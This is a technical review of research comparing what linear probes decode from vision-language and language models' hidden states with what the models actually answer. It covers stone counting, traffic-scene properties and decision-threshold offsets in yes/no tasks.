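Pang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer of the encoder and decoder to predict the number of stones. The training boards had up to 49 stones, and the test boards had 50 to 99. Every probe reached 100% accuracy, so Pang and colleagues conclude that the exact number is still encoded in the last layer before the output.

These probes don't answer the objection about adding, because they also mark tokens one at a time. The test range confirms this, since a classifier trained to predict totals up to 49 would have no class for 75 and would get every board above 49 wrong. The probes show that each stone remains detectable at its own position in the decoder, as expected, because each layer only updates the vector it receives.

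A total would matter most at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Che, Xue and colleagues found that swapping the image tokens' hidden states between two pictures changed the answer mainly before layer 15 of 28. After that, the answer depended mainly on the last prompt token. Information about the stones that is still detectable at the image tokens in later layers may therefore have little influence on the answer.

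Some evidence suggests that larger models do build up totals internally. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with repeated words and visual items. According to Shaffy and colleagues, the paper found that language models accumulate counts across layers and become less precise as the counts grow.

One could look for a total in the small model by training a regression on the state at the last prompt token, using boards with up to 49 stones, and then testing it on larger boards. Success would be much stronger evidence of a total than the hidden number is. Failure would be harder to interpret. With *r* = 10 in the attention formula, a straight line through the shares for zero and 49 stones would give an estimate of 58 for 75 stones, even though the state still distinguishes 75 from 74.

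### The fractured magnitude hypothesis

Pang and colleagues consider the other two explanations ruled out and conclude that the models fail at the step from quantity to digits. Their *fractured magnitude hypothesis* is that VLMs learn separate representations of quantity for pictures and text, rather than one shared number space, and link the two only for numbers they have seen in both forms.

The abrupt failure at 50 fits this better than it fits a gradual loss of precision in the totals, which should produce near misses such as 73 for 75. The model's wrong answers cluster at 49, 5 and 6, and sometimes it gives no answer. Pang and colleagues interpret these as memorised answers that the model gives when it can't map the quantity to a number.

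The model may also answer "5" or "6" because it writes numbers one digit at a time and stops too early. In training, whenever the answer for a picture began with "5" or "6", it ended after that digit, because the board had five or six stones. The model might therefore write the first digit of "57" correctly and then stop. If the 5s come mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones and the 6s from boards with 60 to 69, the model has partly linked the larger quantities to digits, even though it scores 0% on exact match.

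The training data also make failure above 49 likely. The model saw about 410,000 boards, 8,192 for each number of stones from zero to 49, so the right answer was never above 49. Training on these boards lowers the probability of larger answers for any picture, whether or not pictures and text share a representation of quantity.

Pang and colleagues sought more direct evidence of separate representations by switching off the decoder's attention heads one by one and keeping the smallest set that preserved the answer for each task. The sets for stones and letters had no head in common in 73.58% of cases. But the decoder has only four heads, two in each layer. If each set were a single head chosen at random, the two would differ in 75% of cases. It's hard to treat 73.58% as a sign of unusual separation without knowing how many heads each set contains.

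The comparison task is also evidence against a complete break, because a model that can match 75 stones with 75 letters more often than chance must relate the two quantities at least roughly. A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which the model learned a link that is good enough for comparing quantities but not for naming them.

### A large model on small boards

Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger VLM, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. They again matched the stone size to the visual token size. The model's accuracy drops sharply above five stones and approaches zero by 15, while its accuracy at counting letters in strings stays above 50%.

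The average vision gap is below 0.1, so the stones are again individually detectable. Probes on the language model's layers stay above 99% accuracy for the first 40 layers and decline somewhat in the last 20 or so. Pang and colleagues consider this decline too small to explain the failure. But if these accuracies are per token, small declines add up. If errors are independent, 99% accuracy on each of 36 tokens leaves at least one wrong mark on about 30% of boards.

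Other parts of the result fit the hypothesis less well. Qwen3-VL has no known training limit at five stones, so its failure there doesn't reproduce the small model's failure beyond its training range. The two models' errors also differ. For the small model, Pang and colleagues reasoned that uncertainty would scatter the answers around the true count, while a broken link to the digits would produce a few fixed answers. Qwen3-VL's answers are widely spread, and their average drifts away from the true count. By that reasoning, the spread suggests uncertainty about the total, but Pang and colleagues treat it as further support for a broken link.

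An imprecise total would explain such a cloud, and Che, Quan and colleagues found signs of one in the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Across counts from one to ten, its accuracy correlated at 0.78 with how cleanly its final-layer states clustered by count. Some correlation is inevitable in the final layer, but the result raises the possibility that the model fails at adding and not only at naming the total.

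Pang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B to write out a check, such as a count for each row, before its final answer, so the language gap includes any mistakes in this written work. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Give the Model a Finger* that asking the same model to think step by step lowered its accuracy on pictures of dots from 48% to 28%, although it helped on photographs with two to ten objects. When the model answered directly, it stayed at least 80% accurate up to about seven dots.

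Pang and colleagues call the failure structural and argue that more data alone won't fix it, but they didn't test this by adding larger boards to the training set. Training on counting examples does help, at least for two to ten objects. Che, Quan and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on photographs from 65.5% to 73.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 75.2% with added modules that mix information between neighbouring patches.

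The limit also varies widely between models. By the same 80% criterion, Jia and colleagues put the range of two Gemini models at about 150 dots, with wide confidence intervals. Both models generate hidden reasoning, typically about 480 tokens, before they answer, so they may reach the total in several steps instead of reading it from a single hidden state.

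## Traffic scenes and the stage where visual information is lost

When a VLM gives a wrong answer about a picture, the information it needed may have been lost in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model, or it may have reached the last layer without affecting the answer. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by training probes at each stage and comparing the probes' predictions with the model's answers. Theodoridis and colleagues did this for street scenes from a driving simulator and found some large gaps between internal and expressed information, but also errors for which probes near the output did little better than the model.

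### Comparing encoder, projector and answer

An early study, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), tested four commercial models on seven simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap. The models averaged 58% accuracy, while the researchers expect people to score 100%. The researchers then trained linear probes on the vision encoders of two small open models, before and after the projector. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate at detecting overlapping circles and counting the points where two lines cross. The researchers conclude that the language model fails to turn this information into the right words. But probes placed before the language model can't show whether the information disappears inside it or survives to the last layer.

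*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added a probe on the language model's output. The table gives the results in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available VLM. Guessing would score 7% on the first two tasks and 25% on the others.

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
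| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and counting, accuracy drops sharply after the projector, and Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the language model loses the information. Their output probe may exaggerate this loss. The probe averages the hidden states of the output tokens, which mostly reflect the words the model is writing, so it may recover little beyond the answer. In counting, its accuracy is within one point of the answers' accuracy for every model that generates text. The breed could still be decodable at the image tokens or at the last prompt token, where El-Shangiti and colleagues placed their probes. Sometimes even the output probe does much better than the answers. For another model, InstructBLIP, it recognises 95% of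 the everyday objects in one dataset, while the model names only 70%.

The breed probe also learned from 1,500 labelled photographs, while only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. The model may see the differences between breeds without having learned which name belongs to which breed. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) supports this explanation by showing that VLMs do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, although probes find enough information in both cases. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

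*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that depend less on names, such as choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. VLMs often performed at chance on these tasks, even though their vision encoders had the necessary information. Probes on the visual representations were about as accurate at every layer as the encoder alone, so Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to the language model's limited ability to interpret those representations.

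*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports larger changes between layers. Performance on segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into objects or regions, rises over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. A late drop at the image tokens does not necessarily harm the answer, because the question tokens may already contain the relevant visual information.

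### What averaging over patches removes

In the table above, LLaVA's answers about position are more accurate than the encoder probe. The gap is even larger for the 13B version, whose answers scored 74.0% compared with 50.5% for the probe. The language model receives information about the image only through the encoder, and a text-only model scored 25.6% on these questions, so the encoder's output must contain information about position that the probe missed. This is evidence against Chandhok and colleagues' explanation that the encoder loses the layout.

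The probe probably missed it because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the patch vectors. Suppose a picture has *n* patches, one with the vector *d* for a dog, one with *b* for a bench, and zeros everywhere else. The average is (*d* + *b*)/*n* whichever object is on the left. If researchers average the left and right halves separately and concatenate the results, the two arrangements differ:

$$\text{dog on the left: } \tfrac{2}{n}[\,d,\; b\,] \qquad\qquad \text{dog on the right: } \tfrac{2}{n}[\,b,\; d\,]$$

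A linear probe with weights [*d* − *b*, *b* − *d*] gives the first arrangement a positive score and the second an equally large negative one.

Real patch vectors also contain some information about position and about other patches, so averaging doesn't always erase the layout completely. Chandhok and colleagues' encoder probes all scored between 47% and 51%. A probe would score 50% if it could tell a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one but couldn't tell which object was where. That would happen if the average showed which places were occupied but not which object occupied each.

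For questions about position and direction, Theodoridis and colleagues call a property explicitly encoded if a probe can decode it from the overall average, and implicitly encoded if the probe needs separate averages for left and right. When they use separate averages, the researchers supply part of the answer by telling the probe which patches are on the left. Success then shows that the object is detectable in its half of the picture, but not that any single vector represents "left". The vision gap on Go boards similarly shows that single stones are detectable.

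### Street scenes that differ in one property

Theodoridis and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to make sets of pictures that differ in only one property. The properties are the presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrel, the number of pedestrians or barrels (zero to four), the side on which a truck's blinker is lit, the side of the road on which a pedestrian walks, and the direction in which a pedestrian or bicycle moves. They placed the objects 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres from the camera, but omitted 5 metres from the side-of-the-road set because the pedestrian would have been out of view. Each combination of class and distance has 500 pictures, with 400 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

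Matching prevents probes from relying on the background, but it can't remove features that come with the property itself. For example, four barrels cover more orange area than one. Probes on the first encoder layers perform at chance for both presence and count, so simple differences in colour or area are not enough for a probe to succeed, at least after averaging over patches.

All six models have fewer than four billion parameters because computers in cars can't run much larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general models. The two VST models were trained for spatial tasks, and one of them, VST-RL, also went through reinforcement learning. DriveFusionQA is fine-tuned for driving. The prompt contained the possible answers and an instruction to reply with a single word.

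The table averages the published accuracies over the six models at 5 metres, except for the side of the road, where the distance is 10 metres. The encoder probe uses the encoder's last layer. The final probe uses the state of the last prompt token after the language model's last layer, from which the model produces its answer.

| Property | Chance | Encoder probe | Final probe | Models' answers | Lowest and highest model |
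|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 93.8 | 87.0–100 |
| Barrel present | 50 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 90.7 | 82.0–100 |
| Number of pedestrians | 20 | 68.0 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 75.8–86.5 |
| Number of barrels | 20 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 84.9 | 74.2–90.5 |
| Truck's blinker | 50 | 55.2 | 97.8 | 73.2 | 50.0–100 |
| Side of the road | 50 | 69.9 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 63.0–100 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 49.7 | 45.0–53.0 |
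| Bicycle's direction | 50 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 46.0 | 38.0–50.0 |

By the same arithmetic as for the coloured shapes, the final probes must be right on at least 81% of the pictures in which the models miscounted barrels, but the guaranteed minimum for pedestrians is only 28%. DriveFusionQA even counts pedestrians slightly better than its probe does (83.4% vs. 82.2%). Theodoridis and colleagues point out that the barrels stand in a row, while pedestrians can overlap. Many wrong pedestrian counts may therefore involve no gap between internal and expressed information.

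The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is clearest for the blinkers. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL always answer correctly. InternVL3.5 and DriveFusionQA are right in exactly 50 of 100 pictures, as they would be if they always gave the same answer, yet their final probes reach 99.9% and 89.2%. The two versions of VST suggest that training can narrow such a gap. After reinforcement learning, correct answers rose from 58% to 81%, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed (98.1% before and 99.7% after).

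For blinkers at short distances, probes on averaged patches stay close to chance throughout the encoder. In the middle of the language model, chance-corrected accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers. Yu and Lee (2025) offer a plausible reason why the jump happens there in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*. They trained probes to recognise dog breeds from the last token while LLaVA-1.5 answered a fixed question, then changed the question's wording. Accuracy hardly changed in the first four layers, but replacing "show" with "feature" cut it by about 40% at layer 13 of 32. Yu and Lee conclude that the model combines picture and question mainly in its middle layers. If the same holds for the traffic scenes, the last token would contain the blinker's side only after the question had made it relevant.

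Pedestrian direction gives the opposite result. All six models answer at about chance, and the final probes reach only 60% to 67%. With 100 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 64% runs from about 54% to 73%, so these probes recover a little information at best. Probes on separate averages for left and right do better in the middle encoder layers of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but the language model doesn't make the direction explicit.

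For bicycles, the final probes do much better than the answers, but this may have little to do with direction. A bicycle's chain is on its right side, so it is visible only when the bicycle faces right. If the simulated bicycle has a visible chain, a probe could detect it without representing movement to the left or right. Mirror-image bicycles would remove this clue.

### Distance from the camera

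Probes decode the presence of a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly up to 20 metres and less well from 30 to 50. From 20 metres, they no longer reliably recover smaller details such as the blinker's side or the bicycle's direction, though they can still decode which side of the road a pedestrian is on at greater distances. Theodoridis and colleagues place the main bottleneck for distant objects in the vision encoder, because the difference between near and far objects first appears there.

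Averaging probably contributes to this difference. At 30 metres, a pedestrian's bounding box measures 49 by 92 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image, or 0.2% of the area. If its height and width shrink in proportion to distance, the box covers about 7.8% of the image at 5 metres and 0.08% at 50. In an average over all patches, the pedestrian's own patches therefore have a hundredth of the weight at 50 metres that they have at 5. The real effect may be smaller because attention passes some information to other patches. Probing only the patches that show the pedestrian would separate the effect of averaging from a limit of the encoder itself.

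The language model does recover some of the missing accuracy. For pedestrians at 50 metres, Ovis2.5's chance-corrected accuracy rises by 32% between the first and last language-model layers. Since the language model's only visual input is the encoder's output, some of the information must already have been there. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in three VLMs in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. When they blocked some of the self-attention that lets visual representations draw on their context, the language model largely made up for it. A poor encoder score is therefore not enough to tell whether the whole model will fail.

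But dilution in the encoder's average can't fully explain why distant objects are harder to decode. They remain harder to decode in the last layer, where the probe receives the last token as well as the averaged image tokens. For blinkers at 20 metres or more, separate averages for left and right also fail, and the language model doesn't recover the answer.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

InternVL3.5's failure on nearby blinkers is what Theodoridis and colleagues call cognitive, because the final layer linearly encodes the right answer. Its failure on walking direction is mainly perceptual, because the final layer linearly encodes the right answer only weakly, if at all. They suggest a better vision encoder for perceptual failures, and training that better connects visual features with words for cognitive ones.

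A perceptual failure can also start after the encoder. Theodoridis and colleagues name the language model as the main bottleneck for walking direction at 5 metres, because some encoders retain enough spatial structure to infer the answer. A better encoder might therefore not improve performance on that task.

The two labels also describe whole categories of pictures rather than single errors. When a model miscounts pedestrians in 50 pictures, the probe may find the right count in some and not in others. Published averages can't separate these two groups, but you could separate them by comparing the probe's prediction with the model's answer for each picture.

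Whether a model shows a cognitive failure also depends on how the question is worded. In a second test, Theodoridis and colleagues left the possible answers out of the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each one. Accuracy on blinkers fell from 100% to 50% for Ovis2.5 and from 100% to 52% for Qwen3-VL. If probes trained with the new question still worked, the same models would show a large gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy with this prompt, but no gap with the original one.

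One possible cause is competition between words with similar meanings. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 45%, "no" 30% and "none" 25%. The negative answers total 55%, but "yes" is still the most likely single answer. To look for this, Theodoridis and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier on the output scores of about 150,000 tokens, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In many cases, the classifier closed most of the gap using tokens closely related to the expected answers, such as variants of "none".

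This explanation doesn't fit every case. For InternVL3.5 on blinkers, the classifier did only slightly better than the model and relied on unrelated tokens. For one version of VST on bicycles, the classifier set every weight to zero, which may mean that it had too little data, since it had only 24 training pictures per class and a strong penalty. The second prompt doesn't test the explanation because it changed both the question and the way of choosing an answer.

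*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) provides evidence for cognitive failures that doesn't depend on probes. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, Liu et al. found that VLMs often attend to the right part of an image even when they answer incorrectly. Liu et al. then used the model's own attention to highlight those parts, which improved accuracy in several model families without any training. So the models had located useful evidence that they weren't fully using, although attending to the right part of an image doesn't show that a model represents the right answer.

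### Changing descriptions with a probe's direction

To test whether the models use the directions that the probes find, Theodoridis and colleagues steered them, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. They divided the probe's weights by the standard deviations used to scale its inputs, shortened or lengthened the result to length one, and called it *s*. They then replaced a hidden state *h* with

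$$\tilde h = h + \alpha s$$

where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. The model had to describe a picture briefly, with an added instruction to mention the blinker or the side of the road where needed. If adding the vector removes a pedestrian from the description and leaves the rest accurate, the direction can influence what the model says about pedestrians.

For each model and property, the steering test used 50 pictures, excluding those whose original description didn't mention the property correctly. Steering succeeded in 94% to 100% of the remaining cases for presence, 77% to 100% for blinkers and 88% to 100% for the side of the road. Counts were harder to change. Excluding DriveFusionQA, success ranged from 74% to 98% for pedestrians and from 43% to 71% for barrels. For direction of movement, steering didn't have the expected effect.

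These figures come from a lenient test, because Theodoridis and colleagues tried five strengths per picture and counted a success if any worked. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. That comparison would matter most for left and right, where any disturbance that changes the answer is likely to change it to the opposite side. Random damage is a less likely explanation for the presence results, since the rest of the description had to stay accurate.

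Steering also tests something different from the gap in the table, which compares answers with probes on the last token of the final layer. For presence and counts, the researchers instead steered the image tokens at the first language-model layer. Success there shows that the model can use a direction early on, but it doesn't show that the output layer uses the direction found at the end. The exclusions also left only pictures that the model had described correctly, so the experiment gives little evidence about why it fails on others.

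DriveFusionQA shows that good decoding doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Its final probe reached 82% on the number of pedestrians, but steering changed the count in only three of 38 descriptions. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for driving may have weakened the link between the count and the output. They didn't search thoroughly for the best layer and tokens to steer, so a different setup might have worked.

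On real street photographs from the nuScenes dataset, the six probes for pedestrian presence scored between 82% and 98% (168 photographs), and those for the number of pedestrians scored between 62% and 90% (52 photographs). These probes therefore don't depend entirely on the simulator's graphics. Because only 52 photographs were used for counting, the lowest counting score has a wide confidence interval, from about 48% to 73%. Probes for blinkers, the side of the road and direction of movement remain untested on real photographs.

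### What a failed probe means

A drop in probe accuracy from one stage to the next doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. In InternVL3.5, the number of pedestrians or barrels becomes somewhat harder to decode after the projector, then easier again in the language model. The language model receives visual information only through the projector, so any visual information that can be decoded later must have passed through it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how VLMs compare pictures, notes more generally that differences in decodability between layers don't measure how much information was lost.

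A probe can also fail because something irrelevant has changed. When Yu and Lee replaced one verb in the question but kept the same dog, their breed probes became much less accurate in the middle layers but recovered in deeper ones. The new wording may simply have moved the hidden states away from the boundaries the probes had learned.

The final probes for Qwen3-VL-2B may also miss a useful direction because they have 2,048 inputs but only 800 training pictures for a question with two answers. Theodoridis and colleagues didn't try nonlinear probes, which might recover information that a linear probe misses in earlier layers.

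Even at the final layer, a trained probe gives only a lower limit on what is linearly decodable. When DriveFusionQA counts pedestrians, its output layer, which is also linear, does slightly better than the trained probe, so the probe isn't the best linear readout. The difference is only about three of 250 test pictures, but missing information can't explain it.

Walking direction is the best candidate for an error where the model has no correct internal answer. The models guess, the final probes barely beat chance, and steering doesn't work as expected. The probes for pedestrians and bicycles also point in largely different directions. Some encoders still contain clues about walking direction at 5 metres, so the information isn't absent from the whole model. But nothing in these experiments suggests that a correct "left" or "right" for the pedestrian reaches the output layer and is lost only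 there.

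## Answers that lose information at the decision threshold

A model that answers "yes" to every question scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as guessing. But it may still give "yes" a higher score when "yes" is right. The output layer's scores then rank the questions correctly, but the answers don't show this because the model's constant preference for "yes" makes them all the same. In that case, a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may not be detecting any information that the output layer's scores lack.

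In this invented example, a model answers six questions about whether a picture contains a dog. The logit margin here is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is positive.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a dog | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Margin | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model's answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

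The model gets three of the six right. But every picture with a dog has a higher margin than every picture without one, so the margin's AUC is 1. Moving the threshold from zero to 3.5 would make all six answers correct. The threshold offset is the distance between the threshold and the average margin, divided by the standard deviation of the margins. Here it is 3.5/1.7, or about two.

A linear probe avoids this problem because training fits its bias *b* to the task along with its weights. A probe with the same direction as the output layer could therefore score 100% where the model scores 50%. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's doesn't show whether the probe has a better direction or only a better threshold.

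### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

In September 2026, Villuri and colleagues measured how much of the gap between internal and expressed information the decision threshold explains. They studied text models, so their results apply to images only by analogy. Each model received a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and the researchers tested each probe only on structures absent from its training data.

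Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The logit margin, which needs no training, reached an AUC of 0.887, but every margin was positive, with an offset of 4.6 standard deviations. A single threshold, chosen on 29 structures and tested on the 30th, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, and using it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

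The threshold therefore explains 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe. A simple conversion from AUC to accuracy shows that these figures fit together. If the scores for valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold on a balanced test gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

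where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.887 becomes an accuracy of 80%, and 0.964 becomes 90%.

The probe's remaining advantage shrinks in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
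| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's free answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contain neither YES nor NO. This failure is unrelated to the threshold, but it would also look like a gap between internal and expressed information. The probe still adds something at 4B, where it is right on 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudges but wrong on about 30 that the model gets right.

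The offset depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUC changed much less. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the 0.6B model's offset from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations and raised accuracy to 81.9%. AUC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893), so the examples seem to have worked mainly by moving the threshold.

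Some of the probe's success comes from plausibility rather than logic. A probe reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without its premises, probably because negating a sentence often makes it implausible. When the false conclusion only swapped who did what, the score without premises fell to 0.592, while a probe on the full input reached 0.915.

### Offset, direction or missing information

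Suppose a hidden state consists of an average state *c*, a part *d* that depends on the right answer, and noise *ε*. Let *t* be 1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let *u* be the output layer's vector for "yes" minus its vector for "no". Then

$$h = c + t\,d + \varepsilon, \qquad m = u \cdot c + t\,(u \cdot d) + u \cdot \varepsilon$$

The term *u* · *c* is the same for every question and produces the offset. The term *u* · *d* separates questions whose answer is "yes" from the rest. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information.

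| Diagnosis | In the formula | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | *u* · *c* outweighs everything else | high | high | a new threshold |
| Misalignment | *d* is large but *u* · *d* is close to zero | near 0.5 | high | a new direction, found from the hidden states |
| Absence | *d* is too small compared with the noise | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | none of these |

The margin's AUC distinguishes miscalibration from misalignment, and the probe's AUC distinguishes misalignment from absence of the information. Real cases can combine these problems. In the 0.6B model, most of the gap comes from the offset and a smaller part from the direction.

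The scheme leaves out the case where the margin separates the two classes in reverse. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it separated the conclusions almost perfectly but ranked them backwards. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but swapping the two labels would.

In Garcia's text model, for counts from one to nine, rounding a probe's output gave the right count 98.7% of the time, but the highest-scoring digit was right only 13.7% of the time, barely above chance (11%). This looks like misalignment, but each digit can have its own offset, and accuracy alone doesn't rule out offsets as the cause.

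### A task with almost nothing to find

Villuri and colleagues added a spatial task to check that their comparison doesn't always find hidden information. An ant follows moves such as "3 units left" on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. The wrong positions are the true final positions of other paths, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is right. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

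Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers count as absence of the information. With 1,600 trials, the probe's 0.581 is probably not due to chance, but it corresponds to an accuracy of only about 56%.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. By the same conversion, the best threshold would give about 56% accuracy for the margin and 65% for the probe. A new threshold would recover less than half of this gap, so the logic task's result doesn't hold for every task, even with the same model.

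### Clues in the visible answer

The answer in the logic task is a single word, so it can't contain other clues about whether it is right. Many probing studies instead let the model write a longer answer and predict from hidden states whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also did this, and compared the probe with a classifier that used only ten features of the written text, such as its length and format.

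With correctness judged by keywords, the text features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe reached 0.856. With stricter labels from two language models, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the failures were obvious from the text. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted correctness better than every probe.

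### Reading the margin in vision-language models

Studies of VLMs usually omit one part of this comparison. InternVL3.5 may have given the same answer for every nearby blinker, but a classifier that Theodoridis and colleagues trained on its output scores hardly helped, which is evidence against a simple offset.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) calculates the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" at the first answer token. This equals the difference between their scores, because the normalising term cancels.

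A model's offset towards "yes" or "no" is also easy to measure wrongly, because the result depends on which answer tokens are compared. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) shows this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. The model's vocabulary has several tokens for each answer, which differ in capitalisation and in whether they include a leading space. The model always answered with the capitalised forms that include a space. Comparing the lower-case forms without a space gave "yes" in 76.0% of cases, although the model answered "yes" in only 45.2%, so using the wrong pair would indicate an offset that the model doesn't have.

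A real offset can also change between experiments. On the same 3,000 POPE questions about common objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 43% of the time in the runs by Jayakumar and Thilak and 54% of the time in *CAST* (2026). Its accuracy was 86% in both. If the margins are normally distributed, the two groups of pictures lie 2.3 standard deviations apart in one experiment and 2.2 in the other, so the ranking was about equally good and only the threshold differed. In either experiment, the best threshold would raise accuracy by only about one point.

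### First-token scores

In *The First to Know*, an early study of unexpressed information in the output scores of VLMs, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect unanswerable questions, harmful requests and questions with false premises. They trained the probes on the scores of all possible first tokens in seven models.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on deceptive questions fit miscalibration well. When asked directly whether a question was deceptive, the model was right 59.1% of the time and missed 82% of the deceptive questions. The score of an answer token alone had an AUC of 0.913, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 83% with the best threshold. The probe raised the AUC only to 0.969. The probe added more for unanswerable questions about photographs taken by blind people, where its AUC was 0.902, compared with 0.755 for the model's own score, and a new threshold wouldn't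 close that gap.

The probe can use every token's score, so its success doesn't show that the output layer ranks the answers well. LLaVA-1.5-7B turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, which is normally enough to reconstruct the hidden state exactly, so a probe on all the scores has access to the same information as a probe on the last hidden state. The data may also make the tasks too easy. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP, the image-text model whose vision encoder LLaVA uses, also did well on the tasks, and they suspect bias in the datasets. They also found that the signal weakens in later tokens, as the model builds on what it has already written.

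In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured how much information survives at each step. They asked three VLMs whether an object was in a picture, then tried to predict other properties of the picture from the hidden states and from varying numbers of output scores. The table gives the balanced accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent.

| Property | Chance | Best hidden state | Scores for "yes" and "no" | Top 30 to 40 scores |
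|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of image noise | 33 | 100 | 37 | 90 |
| Object's colour | 12 | 85 | 14 | 84 |
| Object's shape | 33 | 100 | 37 | 87 |
| Object's size | 50 | 89 | 56 | 73 |

Two scores contain almost none of this information, but a few dozen contain much of it. This loss isn't a failure, because a yes-no answer doesn't have to convey an object's colour or size. The study would be more relevant to the decision threshold if it compared how well the margin and a probe rank pictures by whether the object is there.

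### Masked objects and absent lamps

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, compared probes with answers about an object's presence. They covered one object in each of 500 photographs with a black patch and asked whether the object was there. Probes on the language model's hidden states were at least 94.92% accurate, while answers taken from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were 80.79% accurate. The researchers conclude that the fault lies mainly in the output layer.

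That may be right, but an offset could explain part of the difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95.4% of the original pictures and 51.0% of the masked ones, for an overall accuracy of 72.2%. If the margins were normally distributed, the best threshold would give about 80% accuracy. Retraining only the output layer reduced the errors, but retraining can change both the layer's direction and its offset. The offset may also differ between objects. In captions for a picture with a remote control, the output layer gave relatively high scores to "TV" and "laptop", although the picture contained neither. Correcting that would take a separate threshold for each object and context.

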